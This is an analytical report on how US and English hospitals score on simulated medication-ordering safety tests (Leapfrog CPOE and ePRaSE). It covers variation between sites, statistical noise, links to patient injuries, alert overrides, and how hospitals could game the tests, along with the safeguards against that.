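Detection of potentially fatal orders has varied more than the overall score. Adult systems caught about 67% of them in the 2010 report. By 2015 the figure was 87%, according to Health Data Management. But among the Medi-Span hospitals studied by Co and colleagues, detection in 2017 ranged from 37% to 57%, depending on the make of the record system. These hospitals averaged 81.2% in 2018, and in 2019 the range was 71% to 96%.

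Hospitals probably didn't switch off half of their most important alerts between 2015 and 2017 and then switch them back on. Some of the drop may arise because the Medi-Span hospitals are only a small part of the national sample. The new set of test orders introduced in 2017 may also have contributed. Leapfrog tells each hospital which potentially fatal orders its system missed, so the hospital can fix those checks before its next test. Scores would then rise quickly while the orders stayed the same, fall when they changed, and rise again as hospitals fixed the newly exposed gaps. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but the figures fit it.

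If it is right, the repairs still protect patients, since each one prevents a potentially fatal error. But the 87% from 2015 would be a poor estimate of how many *other* fatal errors the same systems would have caught. The 2017 figures may be closer, at least for the Medi-Span hospitals. The early tests also included very few fatal orders per hospital, so one or two repairs could raise a hospital's score on them from 0% to 100%.

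### England

Heed analysed the national roll-out of ePRaSE, in which 45 hospitals took part. The reported average for good mitigation was 49.9%, and hospitals ranged from 20% to 73%. The US average of 65.6% measures something different, because Leapfrog counts any relevant warning, whereas good mitigation requires a response of the right strength.

The mandatory scenarios include two insulin errors and a methotrexate error. If a hospital's system responded to these with prominent warnings instead of blocks, all three responses would be correct under Leapfrog's rules, but none would count as good mitigation in England. An English hospital could therefore score well below 50% even if its system reacted to most of the dangerous orders.

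Published accounts of the English research give different numbers of prescribing systems because the numbers refer to different groups of participants. Klein, Tsanas and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation study to quantitatively assess the performance of electronic prescribing systems*, report 68 pharmacists from 45 NHS trusts using 13 different systems. (A trust is an NHS organisation that may run several hospitals.) The 11 systems mentioned in Heed's thesis come from interviews and observations with 32 staff at 22 hospitals, not from the 45-hospital roll-out.

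### What has happened since 2018?

The most recent national figure comes from the Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026), which reports that 66% of hospitals met the group's CPOE standard in 2018 and 90% did in 2025. These percentages measure how many hospitals passed, not how many dangerous orders they caught, so a hospital that catches 61% of the orders counts the same as one that catches 99%.

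The pass rate and the average score are especially easy to confuse for 2018 because the reported figures are the same. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* reports that 65.6% of hospitals passed that year, and Classen and colleagues found an average score of 65.6%. The match could be a mix-up, but both figures could also be correct. Scores in 2018 had a standard deviation of 15.4 points. If they followed a bell curve and the pass mark was already 60%, about 64% of hospitals would have passed.

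The same reasoning gives a rough idea of the average in 2025. If scores were still as spread out as in 2018, a 90% pass rate would imply an average of

$$60 + 1.28 \times 15.4 \approx 80\%$$

If hospitals have become more alike, the average would be lower, perhaps in the mid-seventies. Either average would be a real improvement on 65.6% if the test had stayed the same, but both the test and the standard have changed. In 2016, 74% of hospitals met the older, lower thresholds then in force, according to *Leapfrog*, another report in Becker's Hospital Review. Average scores had been rising, but the pass rate was lower in 2018, presumably because of tougher requirements or the new test orders of 2017.

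Co and colleagues explain that the developers changed the test's content again from 2020, dropping allergies and merging drug interactions with duplicate treatment, and single doses with daily doses. Hospitals did not have to take the test in 2020 or 2021 because of the pandemic, so there is also a gap in the series between the old version and the new one. The category scores from 2017 and 2018 show how much such a reorganisation could change the average score. If all ten old categories had the same number of orders, the 112 hospitals would average 66%. With the same software and equal numbers of orders in the seven remaining danger categories, they would average 58%. The actual numbers may be different, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

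Other changes work in the opposite direction. Hospitals now get credit for pharmacists' monitoring and for not alerting on the excessive-alert orders. The 2025 edition also replaced scenarios to match newer clinical guidelines and to avoid drugs that many hospitals did not stock. No published study has given the old and new versions to the same hospitals at the same time, which would be the simplest way to link the two sets of scores. Without such a study, the scores show that far more hospitals now pass, but not how much detection has changed. Some hospitals are still far behind, and Co and colleagues mention one that scored 26% in 2024.

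Another break may come in 2027. The Leapfrog Group's *Proposed Changes to the 2027 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026), open for public comment until 17 December 2026, would redefine relevant advice to reflect best practice, which for laboratory, monitoring, age and diagnosis checks includes alerts that interrupt the doctor. At present a coloured flag at the side of the screen can be enough. If only interruptive alerts end up counting, a hospital that relies on such flags could lose marks in its weakest categories without changing anything.

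### Who takes the test, and how often

All these averages come from hospitals that volunteered. Classen and colleagues suspect that volunteers care more about safety than other hospitals do, which would make national performance worse than their results suggest. That seems right, although the problem has shrunk as participation has grown, from 157 hospitals in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018 and almost 3,000 in 2024. The 45 English hospitals also volunteered, and the group is small enough for self-selection to matter a good deal.

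In spring 2026 the Leapfrog Group gave no safety grade to 450 US hospitals that had skipped its last two surveys, after a federal court in Florida ruled against it in a case involving five hospitals. Castro (2026), in *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*, counts 2,366 graded and 447 ungraded hospitals that autumn. If the 90% pass rate applies to the graded hospitals and every ungraded one would have failed, about 76% of the total would still pass. Non-participation could therefore inflate the national pass rate, but it could not explain the whole rise from 66%.

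The national study also flatters hospitals slightly in another way. A hospital could take the test twice in a year, and Classen and colleagues kept the better score. Part of the difference between two attempts is luck, because each version contains different orders. Take a hospital that would catch 65% of all possible test orders, and suppose that it takes two versions with 46 usable orders each and changes nothing in between. The standard error of each score is about 7 points, and the better of two such scores is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true value:

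$$65 + 0.56 \times 7 \approx 69\%$$

So luck alone could raise a hospital's score by up to about four points if it took the test twice, but wouldn't raise it if the hospital took the test only once. Any repairs between the two attempts would raise the score further, but those are real improvements.

Hospitals that take the test year after year do better than newcomers, as Co and colleagues note from an earlier study. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* followed 1,183 hospitals that took the test in both 2017 and 2018. Their average score rose from 59.3% to 66.5%, a gain of about seven points in one year, compared with twelve points over nine years for the national average. The new orders in the 2017 test probably explain part of the gain, since hospitals had a year to respond to the problems those orders exposed.

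Repeat testing therefore raises the national average, while the steady arrival of new hospitals lowers it. For a hospital that has never taken the test, first-time results are a better guide than this average. Many years of using its ordering system are no reason to expect a higher score, since the children's hospitals improved only after they started testing.

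## How much do sites with the same product differ?

Hospitals that use the same record system and the same drug database can score more than 60 percentage points apart on the Leapfrog test. Part of the gap is luck, because hospitals get different test orders, but most of it probably comes from differences between their installed systems. The make of the record system explains at most about a tenth of the variation in scores.

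### One drug database in 358 hospitals

Co and colleagues compared Medi-Span with every alert enabled to Medi-Span as hospitals run it. They picked one hospital's 2018 Leapfrog test at random and ran its orders through the fully enabled product on a test bench, a program that sends orders directly to the knowledge base instead of through a hospital record system. They then collected the results of 358 hospitals that used Medi-Span between 2017 and 2019.

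The bench could not run the laboratory and monitoring orders, so the researchers removed those two categories from the hospitals' scores as well. These are the results for 2018:

| Category | Test bench, every alert on | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
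| Single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Route | 50% | 95.3% |
| **Overall** | **94%** | **65.7%** |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

Hospitals' overall scores ranged from 24.2% to 100%. In every category, even allergies, where the average was nearly perfect, at least one hospital's system caught every order and at least one caught none. The same was true of the potentially fatal orders.

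Age and diagnosis account for about 61% of the total shortfall in the seven categories where the bench did better. Hospitals did better only on routes, probably because their ordering menus are restricted. Co and colleagues explain that some of the route orders were unlikely scenarios that Medi-Span's editorial policy did not cover, and that Medi-Span's maker is now adding them.

The bench probably scored 50% on route orders because it missed two of them. It caught everything else, so the 6% it missed overall must be half of the route orders, which makes route orders about 12% of the test. That is four orders if the test had about 34.

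### Is 94% a fair yardstick?

The gap between 94% and 65.7% overstates the protection that hospitals lose through their own choices, because no hospital would want the over-alerting that comes with enabling every Medi-Span alert. One of the pharmacists Heed interviewed in England thought a system with everything turned on would be "almost unusable".

The 94% also carries no penalty for needless warnings. Bates, Newark and colleagues (2019), in *Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records*, state that the excessive-alert orders did not count towards the overall score at the time. Co and colleagues give no result for the bench on those orders, or on the orders that should not trigger a warning in any hospital. Suppose the test had 34 dangerous orders and five excessive-alert orders, and the bench warned about all five. Under today's scoring it would get

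$$\frac{32}{34+5} \approx 82\%$$

Medi-Span may not have warnings for all of those harmless pairs, in which case the score would be higher. In 2018, hospitals correctly gave no alert for 89.7% of the test's excessive-alert orders.

Still, some hospitals scored 100%, so 94% is achievable, and they didn't necessarily do it by warning about everything. Bates and colleagues found that hospitals that alerted on more than one excessive-alert order had overall scores only about 3% higher than the others. The difference should be much larger if indiscriminate alerting were the main way to get a high score. The best hospitals that also avoid needless warnings would be a more useful comparison than the bench.

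Co and colleagues attribute the gap to how hospitals implement and configure the product. That is plausible, but they did not look at any hospital's settings. The bench test also bypassed the record system, so the gap reflects missing patient data and the record system's limitations as well as deliberate choices.

Two of the paper's five authors worked for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span and has an interest in the conclusion that the product works well until hospitals configure it. I would still not dismiss the results, because the hospitals' scores came from Leapfrog and the paper reports the product's poor result on routes.

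 The 94% itself is the figure most in need of an independent repeat, because the researchers relied on the company to run the bench.

### How much does the record system explain?

Hospitals run Medi-Span inside another vendor's record system, which includes the ordering software. Classen and colleagues found that the record-system vendor explained 9.9% of the variation in scores from 2009 to 2018. Co and colleagues found that the vendor explained about 0.1% of the variation among Medi-Span hospitals.

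The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because differences between vendors can explain much of the variation only if the vendors' averages are far apart and enough hospitals use each one. In the national study, vendor averages ran from 53.4% to 67.4%, and the three biggest vendors each supplied between 23% and 31% of the results. Among the Medi-Span hospitals, vendor averages ran only from 62.6% to 65.9%, and 77% used the same vendor.

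The published averages are enough for a rough check. Weighting each vendor's average by its share of the results gives a variance between vendors of about 28 in the national study and 1.3 in the Medi-Span study. The standard deviation of all scores was roughly 17 points in the first and 15 in the second, so the vendors' shares of the variation are

$$\frac{28}{17^2} \approx 10\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1.3}{15^2} \approx 0.6\%$$

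The first matches the published figure. The second is a little higher than 0.1%, partly because Co and colleagues compared adjusted *R*², which subtracts a penalty for each extra variable in the model. Either way, the vendor's share among Medi-Span hospitals is tiny.

The averages were probably closer together in the Medi-Span study for several reasons. It covered four leading vendors, while the national sample included 30 record systems, some with few users. It began in 2017, after vendors had had years to improve their early products. All its hospitals used the same knowledge base, so no vendor's average could be higher because its customers had a better database.

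The study also left out the laboratory and monitoring orders. Laboratory checks depend on the record system receiving blood results, so vendors may differ most on these checks. The 0.1% therefore probably understates how much the record system matters for the full test.

Even 9.9% can matter to a buyer. Classen and colleagues found that hospitals using the most popular vendor scored 11 points higher than hospitals using the small vendors grouped as "other", after adjusting for hospital size, ownership and similar traits. But popularity is a poor guide to scores, since the second most popular vendor had one of the lowest averages.

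Scores vary much more among one vendor's customers than between vendors. Bates and colleagues looked at the four most common pairings of record system and drug database in 2018. The pairings' average scores ranged from 62.0% to 71.7%. Within each pairing, the best and worst hospitals differed by between 64.9 and 86.1 percentage points.

Hospital traits don't explain much of the variation either. In the national study, vendor and hospital traits together explained 14.6% of it. Co and colleagues expected hospitals in a health system to do better than independent ones, because health systems usually have stronger IT departments, but found no association.

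### How much of the spread is luck?

It is tempting to put all the remaining variation down to configuration, but some of it comes from the random selection of test orders.

The size of this effect depends on the number of usable orders. The 2010 results implied about 46 per hospital, but the 2018 test seems to have had fewer. The highest and lowest scores in Bates and colleagues include 13.89%, 26.47% and 94.29%, which match 5 out of 36, 9 out of 34 and 33 out of 35. The extremes in Co and colleagues mostly fit 33 to 38 orders, even without the two missing categories, so about 35 is a reasonable estimate.

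With 35 orders and the 2018 average of 65.6%, random selection alone would give scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.656 \times 0.344}{35}} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 points. The actual standard deviation was 15.4 points. Variances add up, whereas standard deviations do not, so the share due to the choice of orders is

$$\frac{8.0^2}{15.4^2} \approx 27\%$$

With 46 orders, luck's share would be 21%. Both calculations treat the orders as a purely random draw, which exaggerates the effect of luck. If every version has the same number of orders in each category, no hospital can get an unusually easy mix of categories. Under that assumption, the average category scores of the 112 hospitals from 2017 and 2018 give a lower standard deviation from luck, 6.7 points, and reduce luck's share to 19%.

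The true share is probably lower still, because many hospitals catch nearly all or nearly none of a given type of error. For example, hospitals averaged 33.2% on age-related orders, and a test with 35 orders in ten categories has three or four of these. If every hospital had the same one-in-three chance of catching each one, age scores would have a standard deviation of about 25 points, but the actual figure was 38.4. A hospital with its age alerts switched off gets 0% whichever age-related orders it draws, so luck doesn't affect its age score.

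Allowing for this, the choice of orders probably accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of the variance. This is a rough estimate from published averages. Measuring it directly would require hospitals to take two versions of the test without changing anything in between. The rest of the variance includes differences in configuration, but also mistakes by the people entering and recording the orders.

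The same reasoning applies to a comparison that Co and colleagues mention from the 2024 test. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% in one chain of 17 hospitals, and from 26% to 89% in another chain of 16. Within each chain, every hospital used the same record system and knowledge base.

The first chain's range needn't mean much. Among 17 results from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.6 standard deviations apart. If all 17 systems would catch 81% of possible orders and each test had 35 of them, chance would produce a range of about 24 points, which is exactly the range observed. (A fixed mix of categories would make the chance range smaller, so there may be some real differences too.)

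Chance can't explain the differences within the second chain. The scores of sixteen identical systems that caught about 60% of orders would typically span around 29 points, less than half of the 63 observed. Although these hospitals bought the same products, at least some must have had very different protection or made serious mistakes in taking the test.

### The same errors in 45 English hospitals

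The English results show a similar pattern, but with more noise. In the 45-hospital roll-out of ePRaSE, Heed found that scores for good mitigation differed even among hospitals with the same prescribing system, and concluded that the variation was independent of the vendor. That conclusion is too strong. The hospitals used 16 systems, several of which were used by only one hospital, and a moderate vendor effect would be hard to detect with so few hospitals per system.

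Chance may also explain more of the variation. Each hospital had 45 tasks, and 40 of them varied. At an average score of about 50%, random selection of those 40 would give a standard deviation of 7 points, compared with the 11.7 observed. That would be about 36% of the variance, although the same reasons to expect a lower figure apply.

The five compulsory tasks avoid this problem. These are the results for the three orders that a system should block:

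| Dangerous order | Hospitals that blocked it | Intervened but allowed it | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin in millilitres instead of units | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| Toujeo insulin, strength entered as dose | 6 | 29 | 10 |
| Methotrexate every day | 22 | 19 | 4 |

Two hospitals had no valid result for the first order. Daily methotrexate was impossible to order in about half of the hospitals, while four systems let it through without any response. On the other two compulsory tasks, 12 systems did nothing about valproate for a patient who could become pregnant, and 11 did nothing about trimethoprim with methotrexate. The choice of orders cannot explain these differences, but they include differences between products and any recording errors.

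### What hospitals do differently

A hospital can lose an alert without switching off a whole category. Medi-Span lets hospitals set the minimum severity and the minimum strength of evidence for showing an interaction warning. Hospitals can also reclassify an interaction from severe to moderate. If one committee does that and another later limits warnings to severe interactions, the warning disappears, even though neither committee decided to remove it.

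Allergy and duplicate-treatment warnings have similar settings. A hospital can choose to warn only about the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, or about related drugs as well. With the narrower setting, a patient with a recorded allergy to ampicillin could get amoxicillin, a closely related drug, without a warning. Hospitals can also turn duplicate-treatment warnings on or off for particular drug classes.

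Local policy on interruptions varies widely. One participant told Heed that their hospital refused about 99.9% of requests for new pop-ups. Another hospital was working through thousands of alerts a month and gradually switching some off. Some hospitals use other safeguards instead, such as notifying the diabetes team whenever a doctor prescribes insulin. ePRaSE gives no credit for that, just as Leapfrog gave Duke none for its pharmacy warnings, so these choices widen the spread in scores.

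Hospitals can also adjust dose limits. Medi-Span lets each one choose how far an order must exceed the recommended dose before a warning appears. If a hospital set the margin at 50%, the warning for acetaminophen would start above 6,000 mg a day instead of 4,000 mg. It would not appear for 5,200 mg a day, the amount the Pennsylvania patient received on the second day.

Sometimes a hospital gives up on dose rules because they are hard to maintain. One of Heed's participants described a hospital that used one drug catalogue for adults, children and newborns, whose safe doses differ widely. The hospital feared that complex rules would be applied to the wrong patients, so it went back to blank electronic prescriptions and told prescribers to rely on the guidelines.

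Whether a hospital's prescribing system is linked to its laboratory system can depend on both the product and the site. Of the 59 English hospitals that described their systems, only 16 had this link. All eight hospitals using one product had it and none of the 17 using another did, which suggests that the products differ. But four other products were linked at some hospitals and not at others. If one of these products missed an order that conflicted with a patient's blood results at a hospital without the link, the software alone would not explain the miss.

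Even within one hospital, the system can respond differently to different users. English systems often restrict what junior doctors can prescribe. One participant explained that if a drug is outside the hospital's approved list, a junior doctor might have to choose an alternative, while a consultant would get more options. ePRaSE's instructions are now to test with the role that has the fewest restrictions. Before that, some testers were unsure whether to log in as a prescriber or with their own informatics account, so two hospitals with identical settings could have recorded different responses.

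Updates may also make sites differ. When Medi-Span's maker adds the missing route checks, the checks will help only the hospitals that install the new release and leave them on. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the difference between sites comes from old versions. Bates and colleagues warn that safety declines if hospitals stop attending to it as the technology changes, and NHS England staff told HSSIB that they would expect hospitals to repeat ePRaSE after major upgrades or configuration changes.

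This work takes staff time, which some hospitals have more of than others. HSSIB heard that prescribing systems in England need a lot of local configuration and that trusts often underestimate the effort. England has no core national safety standard for what these systems must do, so each trust sets its own requirements, and some lack the expertise to do this well.

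## Does a better score mean fewer injured patients?

A better score probably means fewer injured patients, but nobody knows how many fewer. Only one published study seems to have compared Leapfrog scores with injuries to real patients. It found a very strong link, but it covered only five hospitals, and the effect is too large to accept as reported. The test also checks only whether a warning appears, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings they see.

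### The five-hospital study

Researchers studied 1,000 adult admissions to five community hospitals between October 2008 and September 2010. They counted *preventable adverse drug events*, which are injuries caused by medication errors, and compared the rates with the hospitals' Leapfrog scores.

The rate of preventable injuries was 43% lower for every five-point increase in score (rate ratio 0.57, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.88). The data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 12% to 63% lower. A five-point increase was associated with about four fewer injuries per 100 admissions (4.2, interval 1.1 to 7.4).

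The researchers also counted potential adverse drug events, which are errors that could have injured a patient but did not. When they added these to the injuries, the total had no statistically significant relationship with the score.

That makes it harder to argue that the alerts explain the first result. An alert appears before anyone knows whether the patient will come to harm, so better alerts should reduce both kinds of event. A shortage of events doesn't explain the missing relationship, because potential events are much more common than injuries. The same team found 57.5 potential events and 7.0 preventable injuries per 100 admissions after five Massachusetts hospitals, apparently the same five, introduced CPOE. At those rates, potential events would make up nearly 90% of the combined measure. But many of them may have been minor slips of a kind the test doesn't cover, which could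 have hidden a real effect on the serious ones.

The study linked better scores to fewer injuries, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the count included errors that hurt nobody. *Relationship between medication event rates and the Leapfrog computerized physician order entry* (2014), a summary on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, goes too far in describing the study as reassurance that systems that pass the test are likely to prevent medication errors.

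### Is the effect believable?

If every five points multiplies the injury rate by 0.57, a 20-point difference multiplies it by

$$0.57^4 \approx 0.11$$

which is a fall of 89%. Differences of 20 points between hospitals are common. Ordering software could hardly prevent 89% of these injuries even if it were perfect, because some happen after the order, for instance when a nurse gives a drug to the wrong patient. The absolute figure breaks down even sooner. A hospital with seven injuries per 100 admissions would reach zero after gaining about eight points.

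A ratio from five hospitals may not hold outside their range of scores. The cautious end of the interval is also much easier to believe, since it implies a fall of 40% over 20 points ($0.88^4 \approx 0.60$).

*The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled six studies and found 53% fewer preventable injuries with CPOE than with paper orders. By the five-hospital ratio, a hospital could get the same benefit by scoring about seven points higher on the Leapfrog test, which means catching three more of the 46 test orders. That small an improvement seems unlikely to protect patients as much as replacing paper altogether.

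The score is also too imprecise for such a steep relationship. One hospital's score has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so a five-point difference can easily come from the choice of test orders. Random error in the scores normally makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so correcting for it would make the effect of five points even larger than 43%, and even less plausible.

Chance is a better explanation for at least some of the result. The study had 1,000 patients but only five hospitals to compare. With 200 admissions per hospital and seven injuries per 100, each hospital would have about 14 injuries, and chance could move that number up or down by seven. A simple correlation across five hospitals must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. If the published interval treats the 1,000 admissions as independent, it is too narrow, because patients in the same hospital share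 its doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

The other likely explanation is general quality of care. A hospital that sets up its alerts carefully may also have more pharmacists on the wards or better-trained nurses, and these would reduce injuries regardless of the software. Five hospitals are too few to separate the effect of better care from the effect of better alerts.

The Massachusetts results give some reason to suspect this. Preventable injuries there fell from 10.6 to 7.0 per 100 admissions after the hospitals introduced CPOE, and the effect was similar at each hospital. If some hospitals injured fewer patients because they had better decision support, they should have gained more from the new software. The similar falls suggest that the safer hospitals were already safer when they used paper. This is weak evidence, because it assumes that the two studies covered the same hospitals, and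 a comparison of five hospitals could easily miss a moderate difference between them.

The study is weak evidence that higher scores go with fewer injuries, and very weak evidence of the size of the difference. A hospital that raises its score from 60% to 65% should not expect to prevent four injuries in every 100 admissions.

### Nobody seems to have repeated it

More than a decade later, nobody appears to have replicated the five-hospital study or done another study comparing test scores with injuries. The Leapfrog Group's *Bibliography* (2025) lists 65 works on CPOE and related topics, but none of them does this, and the list omits the five-hospital study. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their five-year project on the test did not assess patient outcomes. Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, told Becker's Hospital Review that better test results "hopefully" mean that systems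 also catch errors that could harm real patients.

Bates and colleagues also write that better test scores were associated with lower hospital mortality, but the study they cite compared hospitals that had CPOE with hospitals that lacked it or did not report, not hospitals with different test scores. For example, 15.2% of heart attack patients died within 30 days at hospitals with CPOE and 16.7% at hospitals without it. The study appeared in June 2008, a month after hospitals could first take the test.

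Even the link between having CPOE and lower mortality is uncertain. *Association Between Leapfrog Safe Practices Score and Hospital Mortality in Major Surgery* found no association between CPOE and deaths after adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals. Neither study can show whether hospitals with better test scores have fewer deaths.

A proper replication would be expensive. Relias Media's *Leapfrog Group Finds Hospitals Implementing Safety Systems but Not Fully Utilizing* notes that there is no good outcome measure for how often medication errors happen in a hospital, so researchers have to look for injuries in patients' records. Suppose that a group of hospitals improved its alerts and preventable injuries fell by a fifth, from 7.0 to 5.6 per 100 admissions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, researchers would need roughly

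$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.070+0.056)}{(0.070-0.056)^2} \approx 5{,}000$$

admissions before the change and another 5,000 after it. That is ten times the size of the five-hospital study, and differences between hospitals would push the number higher. It would still be a better design, because each hospital would serve as its own comparison, which removes lasting differences in quality of care.

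### Do doctors heed the warnings?

The tester records the warning and cancels the order, but on the wards a doctor can usually *override* a warning, which means dismissing it and continuing with the order. If the software warns but does not block, then

$$\text{share of errors stopped} = \text{detection rate} \times \text{share of those warnings heeded}$$

If a hospital's system detects 80% of dangerous orders and its doctors heed one warning in ten, the hospital stops 8% of those orders. A hospital whose system scores 20 points lower, detecting 60%, stops 24% if its doctors heed four warnings in ten.

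*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of warnings overall and 46% to 95% of allergy warnings. So hospitals can get their nearly perfect allergy scores on the Leapfrog test even if their doctors dismiss most of the warnings.

An override can be the right decision. The doctor may know that the patient has taken the drug safely before, or may decide to prescribe it and watch the patient closely. Across the 23 studies, reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate.

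The lowest of those figures matches *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which looked at warnings about drugs and kidney function. Over three years, doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 such warnings. The researchers checked the records behind 289 of the overrides and considered only 85 of them appropriate. If that sample is typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 55% of all the kidney warnings and accepted 22%. Even if every accepted warning was justified, they heeded at most

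$$\frac{22}{22+55} \approx 29\%$$

of the warnings that deserved it. Software that detected every order of this kind would have stopped fewer than a third of them.

Other warnings deserve to be ignored. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 7.3% of 382 warnings clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the figure for all warnings was probably higher. Still, the result shows why an override rate alone is a poor measure of danger. A rate of 80% could mean that doctors are ignoring good advice or that the software gives mostly bad advice.

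The number of warnings also matters. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where users overrode 95% of them. The systems produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, or about 32 for a newly admitted patient prescribed ten drugs. Allergy warnings were among those that users most often overrode inappropriately, which could lead to anaphylactic shock.

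These override rates don't apply directly to the Leapfrog orders, because doctors would probably take a warning about a lethal dose more seriously than an average alert. Nobody seems to have measured how often doctors heed warnings about the specific errors in the test. That measurement would be a useful addition to the detection rate.

### Do higher scores come with more needless warnings?

If hospitals raise their scores by showing more warnings of every kind, doctors may heed a smaller share of them. That would cancel part of the gain in detection, or in a bad case all of it.

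The English results suggest some trade-off. Across the 45 hospitals, Heed found that good mitigation and over-mitigation rose together, with a Spearman correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean that the hospitals ranked identically on both measures. Without one outlier, the correlation was 0.66. Both measures are shares of the same 45 tasks, so an increase in one leaves less room for the other. They can still rise together if the more responsive systems leave fewer tasks without any response.

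Heed notes that this result could be a statistical artefact, or that extra alerting may stop helping beyond a certain point. With a correlation of 0.56, hospitals can also do much better than the trend, though some do worse. One product had a good-mitigation score of only 33% despite over-mitigating 26% of the tasks, and it did nothing about another 41%.

The trade-off looks smaller in the American data from Bates and colleagues, where the hospitals with more needless warnings scored only 3.19% higher. If that figure means percentage points, the five-hospital ratio would predict 30% fewer preventable injuries at those hospitals, since $0.57^{3.19/5} \approx 0.70$. That prediction doesn't account for the extra overrides, which is another reason not to use the ratio to estimate injuries from scores.

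Hospitals as a group also caught more of the dangerous orders without becoming more likely to warn about the harmless ones. Between 2014 and 2018, the average US score rose from 58.7% to 65.6%, while the share of excessive-alert orders that correctly produced no warning rose from 65.7% to 89.7%. Some of the second increase may come from the new test orders of 2017, because the figure had already reached 89.0% that year.

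### Do doctors prefer the systems that score higher?

Hospitals with higher test scores tended to have doctors who rated their software higher, the opposite of what we would expect if high scores came mainly from constant interruptions. Classen and colleagues compared test scores at 112 hospitals with a survey in which 5,689 doctors rated eight statements about their record system, such as whether it made them efficient and whether it was easy to learn. A rating one point higher on the five-point scale went with a test score 1.1 percentage points higher.

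This is a tiny difference, about half an order on a test of 46 orders. The link was stronger for drug interactions, at 4.7 points, and for duplicate treatment, at 2.9. The test takes its excessive-alert orders from these two categories, so irritation with needless warnings should have shown up most clearly there. The relationship was reversed for laboratory and monitoring checks, by 1.4 and 1.6 points, and there was no significant link for diagnosis.

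However, the published scale is probably misprinted. The paper describes 1 as the best rating and 5 as the worst, which would mean that doctors were slightly less happy where scores were higher. It would also mean that they rated reliability worst, with an average of 4.0, and efficiency best, with 2.8, yet doctors are much more likely to complain that their software is slow to work with than that it is constantly down.

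The result is also less certain than it looks. The paper reports a difference of 14.5 points between Northeastern and Midwestern hospitals, with a margin of error of only half a point. With 31 hospitals in one region, 17 in the other and the usual spread of scores, the margin should be around nine points. The calculation seems to treat thousands of doctors as independent evidence, although all the doctors at a hospital share one test score. The margin around the 1.1 points is therefore probably too narrow as well, though Classen and colleagues report the same result when they count each health system only once. On average, only 18% of the clinicians in each participating organisation answered the survey.

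Classen and colleagues speculate that hospitals which keep working on their record systems after installation get safer and more usable software. Such hospitals may well be careful about other parts of patient care too, and that alone could produce a link between scores and injuries like the one in the five-hospital study.

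## Can a hospital pass without being safe?

A hospital can pass without being safe by cheating, by making honest mistakes that raise its score, or by meeting rules that require too little. The Leapfrog test's safeguards would probably catch a careless cheat but not a careful one, and nobody knows how many hospitals cheat. The best evidence comes from *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, in which Jay Holmgren and David Bates studied 1,183 hospitals and found no sign that they had inflated their scores just enough to earn a good rating. Hospitals that narrowly missed the good rating improved more over the following year, and much of that improvement was probably real.

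### How a hospital could cheat

*Gaming* a test means raising the score without making the system safer in ordinary use. For example, a hospital that got the test orders in advance could write a rule for each one. If it knew that the test included an order to inject hydroxyzine into a vein, it could block that order and still allow every other order that gives a drug by a dangerous route.

A hospital could also tune its system during the test. The team downloads the orders at the start of the second three-hour period. Entering them takes about an hour, and The Leapfrog Group advises teams to keep 45 minutes for the answer form. That leaves more than an hour in which staff could read the orders, see what the system misses and switch on more alerts, which they could switch off the next day.

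A hospital can raise its score without knowing anything about the orders by switching on every available alert. Duke's staff wrote in Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare that this would have brought their scores for drug interactions and duplicate treatment close to 100%, but they decided against it because they feared doctors would start ignoring the warnings. That decision hurt Duke's result under the 2010 scoring rules, which gave a hospital the lowest test result unless it scored above 50% on both allergies and interactions, however well it did on everything else. The rules therefore favored adding warnings that Duke's own staff considered dangerous.

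Falsely reporting that a warning appeared is even simpler. Leapfrog's software is not connected to the hospital's ordering system, so Leapfrog sees only the answers that staff type into the form.

A hospital could also take the test on a copy of its system. The rules allow this if the copy's decision support exactly matches the live system's, but the hospital could switch on extra alerts only in the copy. The score would then be wrong even if the prescriber reported every response truthfully.

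### What the safeguards stop

Leapfrog and ePRaSE have several defences against these tricks, and each leaves a gap:

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Control orders that no system should flag | Claiming a warning for every order | Claiming warnings only for orders that look dangerous |
| Excessive-alert orders | Switching on every alert | A noisy system that loses these points and passes anyway |
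| Time limits | Studying each order and writing new rules for it | Switching on whole groups of alerts |
| Random versions, with most misses undisclosed | Learning the orders from an earlier test | Repairs limited to the fatal orders that Leapfrog discloses |
| Ban on sharing test content | Passing orders to other hospitals or to vendors | Sharing that nobody reports |
| Hidden purpose of each task (ePRaSE) | Claiming the expected response | Testers who guess the purpose |
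| Signed affirmation and audits | False answers and special copies | Anything that leaves no record |
| Disqualification and a 120-day wait | Trying again and again | Cheating by a hospital with little to lose |

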